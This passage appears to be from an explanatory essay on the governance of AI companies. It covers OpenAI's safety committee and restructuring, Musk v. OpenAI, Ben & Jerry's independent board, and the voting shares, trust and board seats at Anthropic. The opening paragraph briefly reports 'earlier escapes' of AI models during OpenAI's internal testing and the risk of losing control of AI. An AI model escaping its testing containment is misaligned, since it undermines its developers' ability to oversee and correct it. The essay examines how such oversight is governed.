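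The committee had no release to veto, because all this happened during internal testing. It can also demand safer testing, but its members are part-time directors, and it can act only if someone tells it about the problem. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, but has since assigned it to oversee the investigation. Christiano (2026), the new member, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

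### Whether the mission still comes first

Critics say the restructuring took away the mission's legal priority. Before 2025, OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that they should see their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors' returns were capped at a fixed multiple of each investment, and profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit. Now investors keep their full share of the profits, however large, and on most questions the directors only have to balance the mission against investors' interests. OpenAI promises to benefit everyone, so who gets the money is arguably part of its mission, and the loss of the cap matters even if every model is safe.

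The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, although he was soon reinstated. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was therefore already overstating the case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

OpenAI's defenders can point to the charter's rule that directors must ignore investors on safety and security issues. Fried and Reiter think the rule could apply widely, because many AI projects raise some safety issue. The attorneys general also defined these issues to include everything the safety committee does or decides, so the committee can bring a disputed matter under the rule by taking it up.

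It is hard to tell how far that goes in practice. OpenAI hasn't published its own reading of "safety and security", and the attorneys general are the main outsiders who could challenge it. The law professor Roberto Tallarita has pointed out that their offices are busy and short of staff. They did force OpenAI to change its plan in 2025, but that was one large transaction that needed their cooperation, whereas overseeing its models would mean watching hundreds of routine decisions.

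### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its mission himself. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a vehicle for profit, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

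On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unlawful enrichment, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*. OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit arm in 2017 and created it in 2019. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

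The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) notes, so the verdict doesn't clear OpenAI of that charge. They also did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came without conditions, and that Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, was trying to hurt a competitor.

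The ground for the verdict is a problem for anyone who hopes donors will police a mission, because companies tend to drift from their missions gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift has little evidence, but one who waits until it is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a claim.

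## Checking who can remove the guardians or rewrite the lock

Mission guardians can have a clear legal right to act and still lose, as happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, two companies with outside investors.

### Two boards that used their power and lost

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. Under the deal, Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board with authority over its social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations.

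In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several US states pulled pension money out of Unilever, its parent company, in response. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which continued selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued, but a federal judge refused to block the sale, and a settlement that December left it in place. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped them from speaking out about Gaza. In December 2025 the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever had just spun off and which now owned Ben & Jerry's, imposed a nine-year limit on the directors' terms, so the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues could no longer serve.

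These directors had a contract with the owner, Unilever, but no votes to use against it. Unilever could sell part of the business over their objections, and they could only go to court.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a much stronger legal position, because it controlled the company outright and investors had no say in who sat on it. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

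The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. So we can't tell from this episode whether staff would have backed a board that was trying to stop something dangerous. But the board's legal power was undisputed, and it still could not uphold its decision when nearly all the staff rejected it.

### The founders' share at Anthropic

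Anthropic gives formal votes to three groups that might clash in a crisis like OpenAI's: the founders (Class F), the Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) and employees (Class E). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their Class N shares generally carry no votes.

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company together. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce the 50.1%.

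A majority of the founders who remain in the company that holds the share decides how to vote it. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the share's votes also divide 60 to 40. A serious falling-out among the founders would therefore let ordinary investors, who have no duty to the mission, decide the general vote.

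The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. When three are left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow down a hostile bidder, who has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the directors. They also make the board less responsive to ordinary shareholders, which is why most large US companies have dropped them.

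### The seventh seat

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board, while Ortutay counts only three that the trust can choose alone. The accounts are compatible because the trust elects four of the seven directors but needs approval for one of them. The general vote, which the founders control, fills the other three seats.

The board's nominating committee has to approve the trust's choice for that seat, and also the director's removal unless the trust is alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, employees vote on the question, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. So the committee can't block the trust by itself, but it can force the trust to win an employee vote.

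| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Three of the seven directors | The trust |
| A fourth director | The trust, with the nominating committee's approval; employees if the committee refuses |
| The other three directors | The general vote: 50.1% founders' share, 49.9% Class A |
| New trustees | The existing trustees, after notifying the nominating committee |
| Ordinary shareholder proposals | The general vote |

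Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust's majority gives it power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which gives her influence over the seat on which the trust's majority depends.

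If the trust and the founders disagreed, each could count on at most three directors it had chosen, and the seventh could decide the outcome. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust could likewise outvote the founders with the employees' support. Who already holds the seventh seat also matters, because the trust would need help to remove a director who sided with the founders, while the founders have no reported power to remove one who sided with the trust.

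Employees other than the co-founders vote through Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. OpenAI's staff played that role without a formal vote in 2023, when they saved their chief executive's job. Anthropic's staff might choose differently, since many joined because of its safety mission. But they also own ordinary equity and work for the founders, so they can't judge neutrally whether an expensive safety measure is worthwhile.

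The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for at least five months he would have decided any vote that split the board evenly between the trust's directors and the rest.

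Even with all four seats filled, the trust's power is indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can advise the company and choose directors, but it can't order anyone to delay a model. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

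### Who can change or end the trust

The trustees' jobs look secure. Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The four trustees in November were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. This matters more as founders leave, because the trust would then be the strongest force on the board.

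Somebody must be able to hold trustees to their purpose. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. The trustees may have to defy these same parties, who could sue them for overreaching but would have little reason to sue them for doing too little.

Stockholders originally had a stronger power as well. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats, on the theory that the company would have less need to experiment later. Morley and colleagues presented this as protection for stockholders against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited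 it as a reason to doubt that the trust could resist stockholders. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported that the charter contained voting thresholds for changing the trust, but AI Lab Watch's main concerns remained.

By September 2026, the charter no longer contained a way for other shareholders to override the trust, according to loops. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. By early October, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

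It is unclear what vote would end or amend the trust now that Anthropic is listed. The company adopted another charter for the IPO, so the old thresholds may no longer apply. Delaware law still gives the trust some protection, because a class of shares normally gets its own vote on a charter amendment that would take away its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

A merger may get around that veto. Delaware courts have allowed mergers to cancel class rights that a direct amendment could not have removed, unless the charter specifically covers mergers. The board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so the seventh seat could matter here too. The pre-IPO charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain events, such as a transfer of most of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model, but a warning helps only if the trust still has enough directors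 to act on it.

### Whether investors should have a kill switch

Fried and Reiter defend the termination vote. Their worry about guardians who do too much comes from Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could take a stand mainly at the expense of Unilever's shareholders. Guardians who own no shares don't lose money when they make mistakes. At an AI company, a bad enough mistake could also damage the mission, because a company that cannot raise money or keep its researchers has little influence over how AI develops.

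A termination vote gives guardians a reason to be careful without making them obey investors in every dispute. Because a supermajority is hard to assemble, investors can use the vote only when the guardians have lost nearly everyone's support. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's for this reason, although they don't think it removes the underlying conflict.

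The objection to a lock that investors can open is that it protects least when it is most needed. Investors may disagree about a modest safety budget, but if trustees wanted to withhold a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars, almost every investor would lose money, and a supermajority against them would be much easier to find. Even if no vote is held, trustees who expect to lose one may never try to stop the model, and outsiders could not tell whether they had agreed with the company or given in to it.

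The two cases above give Fried and Reiter a good reply. Neither set of guardians faced a formal termination vote, and both lost anyway. Without an orderly way to remove guardians, angry investors and employees will look for another way. But the disorder had some value, because OpenAI's crisis was so public that it drew years of scrutiny from journalists and regulators. A few large shareholders could end a trust with much less publicity.

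Anthropic's IPO has changed this argument, because the founders' share did not exist when Fried and Reiter made it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ending the trust took two-thirds of the general vote:

- **All public Class A shareholders together:** 49.9%, which is not enough.
- **The founders' share plus a third of the Class A votes:** 50.1% + (49.9% ÷ 3) = 66.7%, which is just enough.

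Under any such rule, investors could not end the trust without the founders, while the founders would need only some of the investors because their own Class A shares would count toward the required vote. So the kill switch would be a stronger check on trustees who upset the founders than on trustees who upset investors. If the trust agreement counts votes some other way, such as by leaving out the founders' shares, the result could be quite different. The trust agreement is therefore the first document to read when judging how secure the trust is.

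### Pressure that needs no vote

Those who want an AI company to put profit first often don't need to remove its guardians. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can slide towards profit even though their structures limit shareholders' power. Skilled employees and the firms that supply money and computing power can exert pressure without a vote, because employees can leave and suppliers can withhold what they provide.

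Anthropic's IPO illustrates this argument. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside it. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year. Its suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, a board considering a long pause in sales would have to work out how to pay for these commitments, regardless of who had elected it.

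Tallarita reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's crisis. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that even inventive structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, and that independent directors with a social purpose do not automatically make a company safer. Even trustees with secure jobs and a firm board majority could misjudge which model is dangerous.

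### The Pentagon dispute

The hardest public test of Anthropic's mission so far came from the US government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense refused to accept any restrictions, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation in August, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

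Goldblatt credits Anthropic's leaders rather than its legal structure for the company's resistance, but the dispute never tested the company's guardians. The chief executive already wanted to refuse the government's terms, so the trust had no need to overrule anyone. It would be a harder test if the chief executive wanted to accept the terms and the trustees objected. The trust would then have to find a board majority, possibly with the employees' help, before the contract was signed.

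Goldblatt doubts that any private structure could withstand a government determined to get its way, or a leader who acts before the board can meet. He still thinks formal controls are useful because they can make a failure visible and consequential enough for outsiders to respond. Anthropic's Class F share has meanwhile tied the company's structure more closely to the leaders who resisted the Pentagon, and those leaders could decide differently next time.
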